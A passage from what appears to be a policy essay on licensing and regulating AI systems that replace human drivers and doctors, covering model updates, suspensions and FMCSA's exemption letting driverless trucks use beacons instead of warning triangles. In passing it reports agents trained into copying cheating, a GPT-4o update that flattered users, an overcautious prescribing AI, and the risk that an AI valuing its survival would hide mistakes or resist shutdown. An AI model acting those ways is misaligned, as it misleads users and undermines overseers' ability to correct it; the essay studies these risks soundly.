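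The state still has to decide how many notices are too many. A Californian can lose their licence after collecting four points in a year, and most ordinary traffic violations count as one point. A fleet that drives 100 million miles a year would reach four almost immediately. A person who drives 13,000 miles a year reaches four points by committing a one-point violation every 3,250 miles, and a fleet held to that rate could commit about 30,000 a year before losing its permit. Neither limit makes sense, and it would be more useful to look for repetition, because ten cars that make the same illegal turn at different junctions probably share a fault. But police notice few violations, so the regulator would also need the cars' own records.

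Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take responsibility for how a car drives before the car may drive itself on the road, and the car must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for speeding or running a red light. The regulator can fine the company, order it to fix a problem, or suspend the car's authorisation to drive itself. Withholding safety information or giving false information is a crime, and managers can be personally liable. Under an earlier law, the insurer compensates victims first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault, so an injured person does not have to find the error in the software.

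British ministers plan to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody knows yet how firmly the regulator will use these powers. On paper, though, the scheme replaces more parts of a driver's licence than California's notices do, covering permission, identity, discipline and compensation.

The United States has no driving test for automated driving systems. Lockridge reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration plans to develop the first objective standards for their competence, which could eventually set a minimum for how well they must drive before they are allowed on public roads. But the agency is only preparing an advance notice, which asks for comments before it proposes anything, so a final rule is a long way off.

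Two features of American law could weaken such a test. States license drivers, while the federal government regulates vehicles, and an automated driving system is both driver and vehicle. The federal strategy leaves licensing with the states, so a state might accept the federal test or add its own. Carmakers also normally certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards. Unless that changes, they would decide whether their own systems pass the test, and the regulator would check the results only later.

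### Discipline without a career

A doctor tempted to cut a corner knows that doing so could end their career. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that an AI system faces no such pressure. Engineers can retrain, restrict or switch off the system, but it has no professional standing to protect when it chooses what to do, and the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it.

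Nobody holds an autopilot or a pacemaker accountable either, and regulating the company has worked fairly well for both. DeBardeleben accepts much of this reply, but points out that liability mainly applies after the harm, unless it leads the company to set up controls beforehand, such as limited access, independent approval and checkable records. Making an AI care about its own survival would be a poor substitute for the career a human licence holder could lose, because the AI might then hide its mistakes or resist being shut down.

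The difference matters less than it first appears, because fear of discipline is only one reason that doctors behave well, and DeBardeleben concedes that institutional pressure on people is often weak. An AI also has no debts or tiredness to tempt it into a shortcut, but training can create other kinds of shortcuts, as it did in the agents that copied their teammates' cheating. If the company earns more when its system approves more renewals, the people who set the approval threshold face the pressure that the doctor once did, so they should be subject to discipline. A regulator could require a named executive to sign off on each change to that threshold.

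Insurance requirements also need to change. Insurers can cover a thousand doctors cheaply because the doctors rarely make the same mistake in the same year. Suppose an AI handles a million prescription renewals and one undetected drug interaction harms one patient in 10,000. At $400,000 each, the 100 claims would total $40 million. A common American malpractice policy for one doctor pays at most $1 million per claim and $3 million a year. A rule that requires only "malpractice insurance" could leave most of those patients without compensation, so the minimum cover should grow with the number of people the system serves.

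### When an update replaces the practitioner

A licence can last for years because people change slowly. A doctor who is competent one day will almost certainly be competent the next. But a company can replace an AI's underlying model overnight, and the new one may behave differently in ways nobody intended.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had started flattering users and encouraging bad decisions. OpenAI had released the update because automatic tests and user trials looked good, although a few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Bean and colleagues found the same kind of failure, in which ordinary test scores did not predict how a model would behave with people.

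Small adjustments can matter too. After doctors found Doctronic's system overcautious, a Doctronic founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If the 31 percent figure applied to every refusal, approving those cases would raise renewals from 72 to about 81 percent of requests. That might benefit patients, but the system's record of safe approvals would then come from a more cautious version than the one in use.

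The Doctronic agreement requires written approval for changes to the company's plan, but the plan already includes regular updates and "continuous improvement". The agreement doesn't explicitly require a new model to go back to the first stage of review. Under that wording, a version that no doctor has supervised could operate with the same freedom that an earlier version gained through review.

The FDA can deal with this by locking the version it tested, as it did with Hologic's smear-reading algorithm. Locking is safe but prevents improvements. The FDA can also approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes, which describes what the manufacturer may alter and which tests each new version must pass. Changes within the plan need no new application. This works well for predictable changes, such as retraining on images from a new scanner. Such a plan is harder to write for a general language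 model, because a new model may differ in every respect at once.

### When a suspension removes every copy

When a medical board suspends a doctor, it protects that doctor's patients, and colleagues can usually take over the work. Suspending an AI model stops a fault within minutes everywhere the model is used, whereas no medical board could as quickly stop a bad habit shared by thousands of doctors.

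In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company. The car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise soon stopped its driverless cars nationwide and changed the software in 950 of them. Stopping only the car in the crash would have been pointless, because every car ran the same software. The suspension also caused the public little inconvenience, because people could take other taxis.

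Suspending an AI would be much more disruptive if people had come to depend on it. Suppose an AI renews 100,000 prescriptions a month and a doctor needs three minutes for each. Suspending it would suddenly give doctors 5,000 more hours of work a month, enough for about 30 of them working full-time. In a state short of doctors, some patients would run out of medicine. A regulator may therefore hesitate to suspend a system even when it has become dangerous, and the company will know that.

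A suspension can also affect more people than intended. DeBardeleben gives an example from 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it briefly suspended both models for everyone.

Measures narrower than a full suspension can reduce the disruption. Utah took two drugs off Doctronic's list without stopping the rest, and in the newer trials a severe injury sends all cases back to doctors instead of ending the service. A company can also go back to the previous version of its system, which is impossible with a doctor who has picked up a bad habit. This requires keeping the old version ready to run, and it doesn't help if both versions have the fault. For widely used systems, the regulator should also require a tested plan for who will do the work during a suspension.

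The licence has to identify what the regulator suspends. If three companies build prescribing services on one model, suspending one company leaves the same possible fault in the other two services. But naming the model is not enough, because its instructions, sources of information and approval threshold also affect what it does. A licence for an AI should list the model and these other parts, and the regulator should be able to find every service that shares a faulty part.

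### When to examine again

Retesting everything after every change would be wasteful, and it would discourage companies from fixing small faults quickly. The test should depend on what has changed:

| Trigger | Test |
|---|---|
| A new underlying model | The full exam, with real people, and a return to supervised practice |
| New instructions or a new approval threshold | Old and new versions on the same stored cases |
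| A wider scope, such as another group of drugs or another city | An exam on the new part, then supervised practice there |
| A change outside the software, such as a new drug warning or road sign | Cases built around the change |
| A serious injury, or an unexplained shift in approvals | Full human review until somebody finds the cause |
| A fixed period without any of these | A random sample of recent work, and new exam questions |

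Comparing two versions on stored cases can save a lot of work. If they decide differently in 3 percent of 10,000 cases, doctors need to examine only those 300 to judge what the update changed. The method cannot find mistakes that both versions make. It also misses changes in conversation, because the new version might have asked the patient different questions. It therefore cannot replace the test with real people when the underlying model changes.

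Supervised practice after a new model is introduced also requires more cases than Utah's first stage provides. If an update doubled the rate of mistakes from 1 to 2 percent, doctors would have to review about 2,300 separate cases from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. With 250 cases from each, they would expect two or three mistakes from the old version and five from the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At three minutes a case, reviewing 2,300 takes 115 hours. A company with 100,000 renewals a month could do that for each new model, though probably not every week.

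Companies will be tempted to describe large changes as small ones. They should have to log every change, including a supplier's changes to the underlying model, and the regulator should audit some of the changes made without a full exam. Companies could release an urgent safety fix before the exam, with doctors reviewing every case until the updated system has taken it.

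## How regulators decide whether a replacement is safe enough

When a company updates an AI, a regulator can run the old and new versions on the same cases. Comparing a machine with the person it replaces is harder, because the two work and fail in different ways. American trucking law has a general test for such comparisons, which regulators used in October 2026 to let driverless trucks stop on the highway without setting out warning triangles.

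### The equivalent-safety test

FMCSA, the trucking regulator, may exempt a company from a safety rule if safety would probably be at least as high with the exemption as without it. The European study of airliners with one pilot at the controls used a similar test.

A company seeking an exemption must show that its replacement is safe enough, under requirements set out in FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024). It must name the rules it wants to be exempt from, analyse the effect on safety, and describe specific countermeasures. FMCSA then publishes the application, invites comments, and gives reasons for its decision. It denies the application if the evidence is too weak to show safety either way. An exemption can last five years, and the agency can renew it.

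The law compares the exemption with what would happen "absent such exemption", which is ambiguous. Without an exemption, the freight might travel on a truck whose driver sets out the triangles perfectly, or on one whose driver sets them out late or not at all. The driverless truck might also run anyway, with somebody driving out to it whenever it breaks down. A replacement could pass against one of these baselines and fail against another. The word "likely" in the test also leaves room for judgement, since the law sets no required number of tests or miles.

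### Why a stopped truck needs triangles

Drivers coming up fast behind a stopped truck may not realise in time that it isn't moving. The truck's driver must therefore turn on the hazard flashers and, within ten minutes, set out three reflective triangles or a set of flares. On an ordinary two-way road, one triangle goes about 10 feet from the truck and the other two go 100 feet away, one in each direction. On a divided highway, all three go behind the truck, the farthest at 200 feet. If a bend or hilltop within 500 feet hides the truck, the driver must place a triangle on that side, up to 500 feet away.

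Limits on driving hours exist because of a human weakness, but the warning triangle rule relies on a person's ability to get out of the truck and place the triangles. A driverless truck has nobody to do this. Flashing lights on the cab were not a lawful substitute because they were not on the list of approved warning devices and another rule required most outside lights to burn steadily.

A company could still comply by sending somebody to the truck. Aurora's *Standing Up for Safety* said the company would be able to follow the rules without an exemption when it launched driverless trucks in April 2025. But reaching every breakdown within ten minutes would take many people, and the companies argued in their application that the alternatives were needlessly costly.

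### The first refusal

In 2023 Aurora and Waymo, which then had a trucking division, asked for an exemption to use amber beacons mounted high on the cab that flash forward and backward. They wanted the exemption to cover all similar companies and "any configuration of similar effectiveness". FMCSA received 51 comments, of which 25 supported the idea, 25 raised concerns and one was neutral.

The companies submitted two studies. In Waymo's, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute had 48 people drive past a stopped truck on a test track. Participants generally preferred the beacons, but when asked which device better signalled a stopped truck, eight out of ten of those who answered chose the triangles. In daylight, just after a curve, all 12 drivers noticed the truck with triangles, compared with 9 of 12 with beacons.

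Aurora parked a truck beside Interstate 45 in Texas and used its sensors to record how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted. Slightly more of them responded to the beacons overall, but fewer did so in five of the eight combinations of road shape and lighting. The beacons were on for only about 64 minutes in total.

FMCSA refused the exemption in December 2024. It objected that the companies had not properly defined the device, wanted permission for unknown fleets nationwide, and had tested in only a few places. In both studies a person also appeared to have switched on the lights, so neither showed that an automated truck would do this by itself.

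FMCSA read too much into some of the results. It called the beacons "significantly worse" at the daytime curve, but if 3 of the 24 drivers were going to miss the truck with either device, all three would end up in the beacon group by chance about 11 percent of the time. If the two devices were equally good, beacons would still do worse in at least five of eight comparisons about 36 percent of the time. These results leave open whether beacons are worse, and under the test that uncertainty counts against the applicant.

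A more serious flaw was that neither study included a truck with no warning device. If passing drivers react mainly to the truck and its ordinary hazard flashers, triangles and beacons will seem equally effective even if neither adds much. Finding them equal is therefore useful only if the study also shows that at least one of them works.

### The five-year exemption

Aurora sued, then settled with the new administration in October 2025 and received a limited waiver, according to Reason's *Driverless Cars* (2026). FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) set much more precise terms than the original request. The beacons had to be at least 100 inches above the ground and have two power sources. The trucks had to stay mainly on interstate highways and carry no hazardous materials, and the company had to report any crash while the beacons were on or should have been on.

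The waiver lasted three months at a time, and FMCSA kept renewing it. In the first three months, 34 Aurora trucks covered over 500,000 miles and used their beacons for nearly ten hours in total. Aurora reported no faults, and no collisions while its trucks were stopped with their beacons on. According to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), Aurora submitted this record and the same two studies from 2022 when it applied for a full exemption.

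FMCSA granted the exemption from October 7, 2026 to October 7, 2031. Cruz (2026), in *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*, lists the conditions:

- The beacons must come on as soon as possible, and within five minutes at most. They must stay on, together with the hazard flashers, until the stop ends.
- They must meet brightness standards and have backup power.
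- Each truck may use the exemption only where its operator has validated the driving system.
- Trucks may not carry passengers or hazardous materials.
- Operators must report every year, and within five days of certain accidents.
- Other companies with equivalent trucks can join by notifying FMCSA and showing that they meet the conditions.

These conditions address the complaints about a vaguely described device and poor monitoring, but it is less clear what addressed the complaints about the evidence. FMCSA relied on Aurora's earlier studies and test data together with the new conditions, and ten hours of beacon use cannot have resolved much of the concern.

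The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents small trucking businesses, opposed the exemption. Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026) reports that the association found the studies too narrow to cover the curves, hills, weather and trailers that trucks encounter. Its members have jobs to protect, but their best argument doesn't depend on that. One commenter, Michael Eaton, pointed out that triangles help mainly by warning people at a distance from the truck, and a light fixed to the cab cannot be placed back down the road.

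Suppose a truck breaks down just past a bend on a two-lane road, where approaching drivers can see only 250 feet ahead. At 45 miles an hour, or 66 feet a second, beacons alone would give them less than four seconds before they reach the truck. American road designers allow 360 feet for a car to stop from that speed. If there were a triangle 500 feet before the truck, drivers would see it when they were still 750 feet from the truck, which would give them over eleven seconds.

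Beacons compare much better with triangles on an interstate. Engineers design those roads so that drivers can normally see far enough ahead to stop, and at night a bright light is visible from farther away than a reflector. Beacons can also start flashing at once, whereas triangles may not be in place for ten minutes and can blow over. The exemption is probably justified for most interstate stops, but much harder to justify for a blind bend near a warehouse.

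OOIDA also worries about failures. Its president, Todd Spencer, noted in FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks* that reflectors and flares don't depend on vulnerable technology. Backup power addresses part of this concern, but it would not help much if the truck were on fire or lying on its side.

### What the comparison left out

The law refers to a "level of safety", which could include anything the driver does. In practice, a company seeking an exemption from one rule measures how well its replacement serves that rule's purpose. Both beacon studies measured whether passing motorists noticed the truck and reacted to it.

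A driver who carries a triangle 200 feet back down the road walks past most of the truck and may notice a smoking brake, leaking fuel, cargo in the next lane or an injured person. Neither study covered this benefit. The same section of the regulations also requires trucks to carry a fire extinguisher, and Aurora's waiver left that requirement in place even though a driverless truck has nobody aboard to use one.

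The agency has also been inconsistent about one benefit of beacons, that no driver has to walk into traffic. In 2024 it did not count this benefit because the companies' trucks would have no driver to protect. In 2026 it stressed the benefit when it granted the exemption. The later view makes sense if the alternative is a truck with a driver, but then the comparison should also include everything else that driver would have done.

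A company may also apply for one exemption after another. Beacons might be as safe as the triangles, and an enhanced inspection as safe as the driver's daily check, without anyone asking what else is lost when the truck has no driver. FMCSA could reduce this problem at little expense by having applicants study a few hundred ordinary breakdowns and record everything the drivers did.

### Five ways to change a rule

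Besides granting an exemption, a regulator can delete the rule, rewrite it as a duty that a machine can perform, or set a *performance standard*, which specifies a result and lets companies choose how to achieve it. It can also ask for a *safety case*, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the whole system is safe enough for a particular use.

| Instrument | Example | What it needs | Where it fails |
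|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Beacons instead of triangles | Evidence from the company, and a regulator that monitors the conditions | It covers one rule at a time, and decisions can take years |
| Deletion | No brake pedal in a vehicle that nobody can drive | Good reason to think the rule does nothing else | Unstated functions disappear without anyone weighing them |
| Translation | An elevator that returns to the designated floor by itself in a fire | A full account of what the person did | It may carry over only the duties that somebody wrote down |
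| Performance standard | A maximum stopping distance | A result that someone can measure in a repeatable test | Companies can neglect whatever the test leaves out |
| Safety case | A manufacturer's argument that its driverless truck is safe on a given route | Expert reviewers who can say no | It may be worthless if nobody checks it |

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicles, is using several of these instruments at once. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* reports that the agency has acknowledged that its exemption process was designed for conventional vehicles and is too slow for automated ones, and has promised to speed it up. Overdrive's *DOT clearing way for driverless trucks with wiper, mirror, steering exemptions* reports that the agency has streamlined and broadened its exemption programmes and plans to change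 ten standards, including those on wipers, mirrors, sun visors and brakes.

NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, argues that it makes no sense to require a brake pedal in a vehicle that people will never drive, though the vehicle must still meet braking standards. Dropping the pedal requirement while keeping the braking standards is sensible, but the pedal may have another use. During the San Francisco blackout, people had to retrieve some of the stalled Waymo cars by hand. A car with no pedals or steering wheel would be harder to move, so NHTSA should require some other way for a firefighter to get it off the road. Morrison has separately warned manufacturers that a vehicle that can't deal safely with first responders is a danger to the public.

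NHTSA has also noticed at least one function of human drivers that no rule mentioned. People can look at a driver to judge whether they have been seen, which they can't do when the seat is empty. Garner-Bunch (2026), in *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*, reports that the agency wants to allow lights that identify driverless vehicles. Pedestrians could tell from the lights that no human is driving, but not whether the software has noticed them.

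For stopped trucks, a performance standard would probably work better than a list of approved devices. PolicyRisk's *Autonomous Trucks Seek Exemption for High-Tech Breakdown Alerts* (2025) describes an application to use electronic boards with messages such as "MOVE OVER". Under the present system, the applicant needs its own exemption. A standard could instead require that approaching drivers get, say, eight seconds of warning wherever a truck may stop. Companies could then use beacons, boards or a device that drops reflectors behind the truck, and avoid roads where none of these works.

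A safety case is the only one of the five that covers the whole system, so it offers the best chance of finding a function that no rule mentions. How well it works depends heavily on the reviewer. In Land Line's *Hundreds of truckers speak out against driverless truck exemption* (2026), Spencer objects that the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require companies to write safety cases but not require the government to verify them. Companies might not have to submit them before putting trucks on the road.

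This objection is serious because people who already believe a system is safe tend to write poor safety cases. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger, and that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined its preparation.

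### The case for dropping the human rule

Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, thinks lawmakers worry too much about what machines might do and too little about what people already do. Her main complaint in *Automation Rights* (2024) is that laws increasingly require a human in the loop where the stakes are highest, even where automation has outperformed people. She blames this partly on a preference for the status quo and partly on a double standard, in which people expect machines to be perfect but don't hold other people to any standard.

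Lobel would compare machines and people directly on six points: performance, access and scale, explainability, how easily failures can be traced, prospects for improvement, and liability. Where the machine clearly wins, Lobel argues, the law should let people demand it and should sometimes forbid human intervention. Lobel therefore supports the California governor's vetoes, in 2023 and 2024, of bills requiring a human safety operator in self-driving trucks. Lobel considers job losses a real problem, but thinks governments should address them through retraining, taxation and social welfare, without pretending that they are a safety problem.

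This is a good argument against requiring a person by default, and it fits what happened with nurses' double-checks and bored supervisors. Some of Lobel's evidence is weaker. The essay cites NHTSA's figure that human error causes 94 percent of serious crashes, but NHTSA was counting the last failure in the chain of events before each crash and cautioned against treating it as the cause. Lobel also points out that airliners must use autopilot when they fly only 1,000 feet above one another. This is good evidence of autopilot's precision, but those airliners still have two pilots in the cockpit.

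The six points also go further than the test for truck exemptions, because they include liability and the tracing of failures. But Lobel's scheme judges performance by "desired outcomes", so someone still has to list those outcomes first. The method could easily favour beacons over triangles without anyone thinking of the smoking brake.

The best evidence for Lobel's side comes from driverless cars. In a 2024 paper in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo examined 7.1 million miles of driving with nobody at the wheel. The cars were in about 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 2.8 for human drivers in the same places. A larger study in the same journal in 2025 covered 56.7 million miles. Per mile, the cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers did, 92 percent fewer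 crashes that injured pedestrians, and 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, though the last figure is based on very few crashes.

The reductions are too large to be due to chance, but they have limits:

- Waymo's own researchers did the work. They took the crashes from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, but the mileage came from Waymo.
- Many human crashes never reach the police, so the human rate is partly an estimate.
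- The miles came from ordinary streets in a few mostly warm cities, which tells us little about freeways, snow or 40-ton trucks.
- The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Britain's new law sets a stricter standard, the careful and competent driver.

Crash rates also leave out harm that doesn't involve a collision, such as the delay when Waymo cars held up an ambulance during the blackout.

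### The case for replacing the protection first

The studies can measure injuries because human drivers cause them fairly often. When a type of failure is rare, a record without any such failures is weak evidence of safety until it is very long.

Suppose a failure has probability p in each mile, independently of the other miles. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3, because e^(−3) is 0.0498. This gives the same limit as for shared errors between two AIs: after n miles without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The sum also works for hours:

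| Record with no event | Highest rate still plausible | Human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours with beacons on, no collision | 1 every 3.3 hours | Unknown |
| 3.8 million miles, no injury claim | 0.79 per million miles | 1.11 per million miles |
| 250 million miles, no death | 1.2 per 100 million miles | About 1.2 per 100 million miles |

The middle row comes from a 2024 study by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues at Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo's cars had no injury claims against them in 3.8 million miles, just enough distance to show that they did better than human drivers.

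Comparing death rates requires far more driving. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 0.7 deaths in 56.7 million miles, with a roughly even chance of causing none. Showing that a driverless car is no deadlier than the average human driver takes about 250 million miles without a death, or about 395 million miles with one death. The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same, but companies update it many times over such distances.

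Aurora's ten hours are the weakest record in the table. They are too few to rule out even an implausible rate of one collision every few hours, so FMCSA must have relied on the beacons' design rather than their record. If a stopped truck with triangles were hit once every 10,000 hours, showing that beacons are no worse would take 30,000 hours without a collision. At the rate Aurora's trucks used their beacons, that would require 1.5 billion miles, or about five years of driving for 5,000 trucks, and the exemption would be expiring by then.

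A requirement to have such a record in advance would be impossible to meet, since only trucks on public roads can produce it. It could also do harm. If driverless cars reduce injury crashes from 2.8 to 0.6 per million miles, leaving 250 million miles to human drivers would result in about 550 more injury crashes.

But regulators don't need a long record before they require a replacement constraint. Road engineers understand why a driver needs to see a hazard before a bend, and a device that provides this warning is useful even if there is never enough data to prove it. When a replacement is cheap and the risk is known, it makes sense to require it before removing the human rule. When requiring it would delay a machine that clearly prevents injuries, the regulator has to weigh the delay against the danger, and Lobel's comparison becomes more persuasive.

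Regulators can also let the number of vehicles grow as evidence accumulates. Aurora had 109 trucks when it applied, and expected more than 200 by the end of 2026 and thousands within five years. FMCSA could have capped the number of exempt trucks and raised the cap after each good annual report. The waiver required operators to report how often the beacons came on, for how long, where and why. FMCSA should also ask them what the first person to reach each stranded truck had to do.
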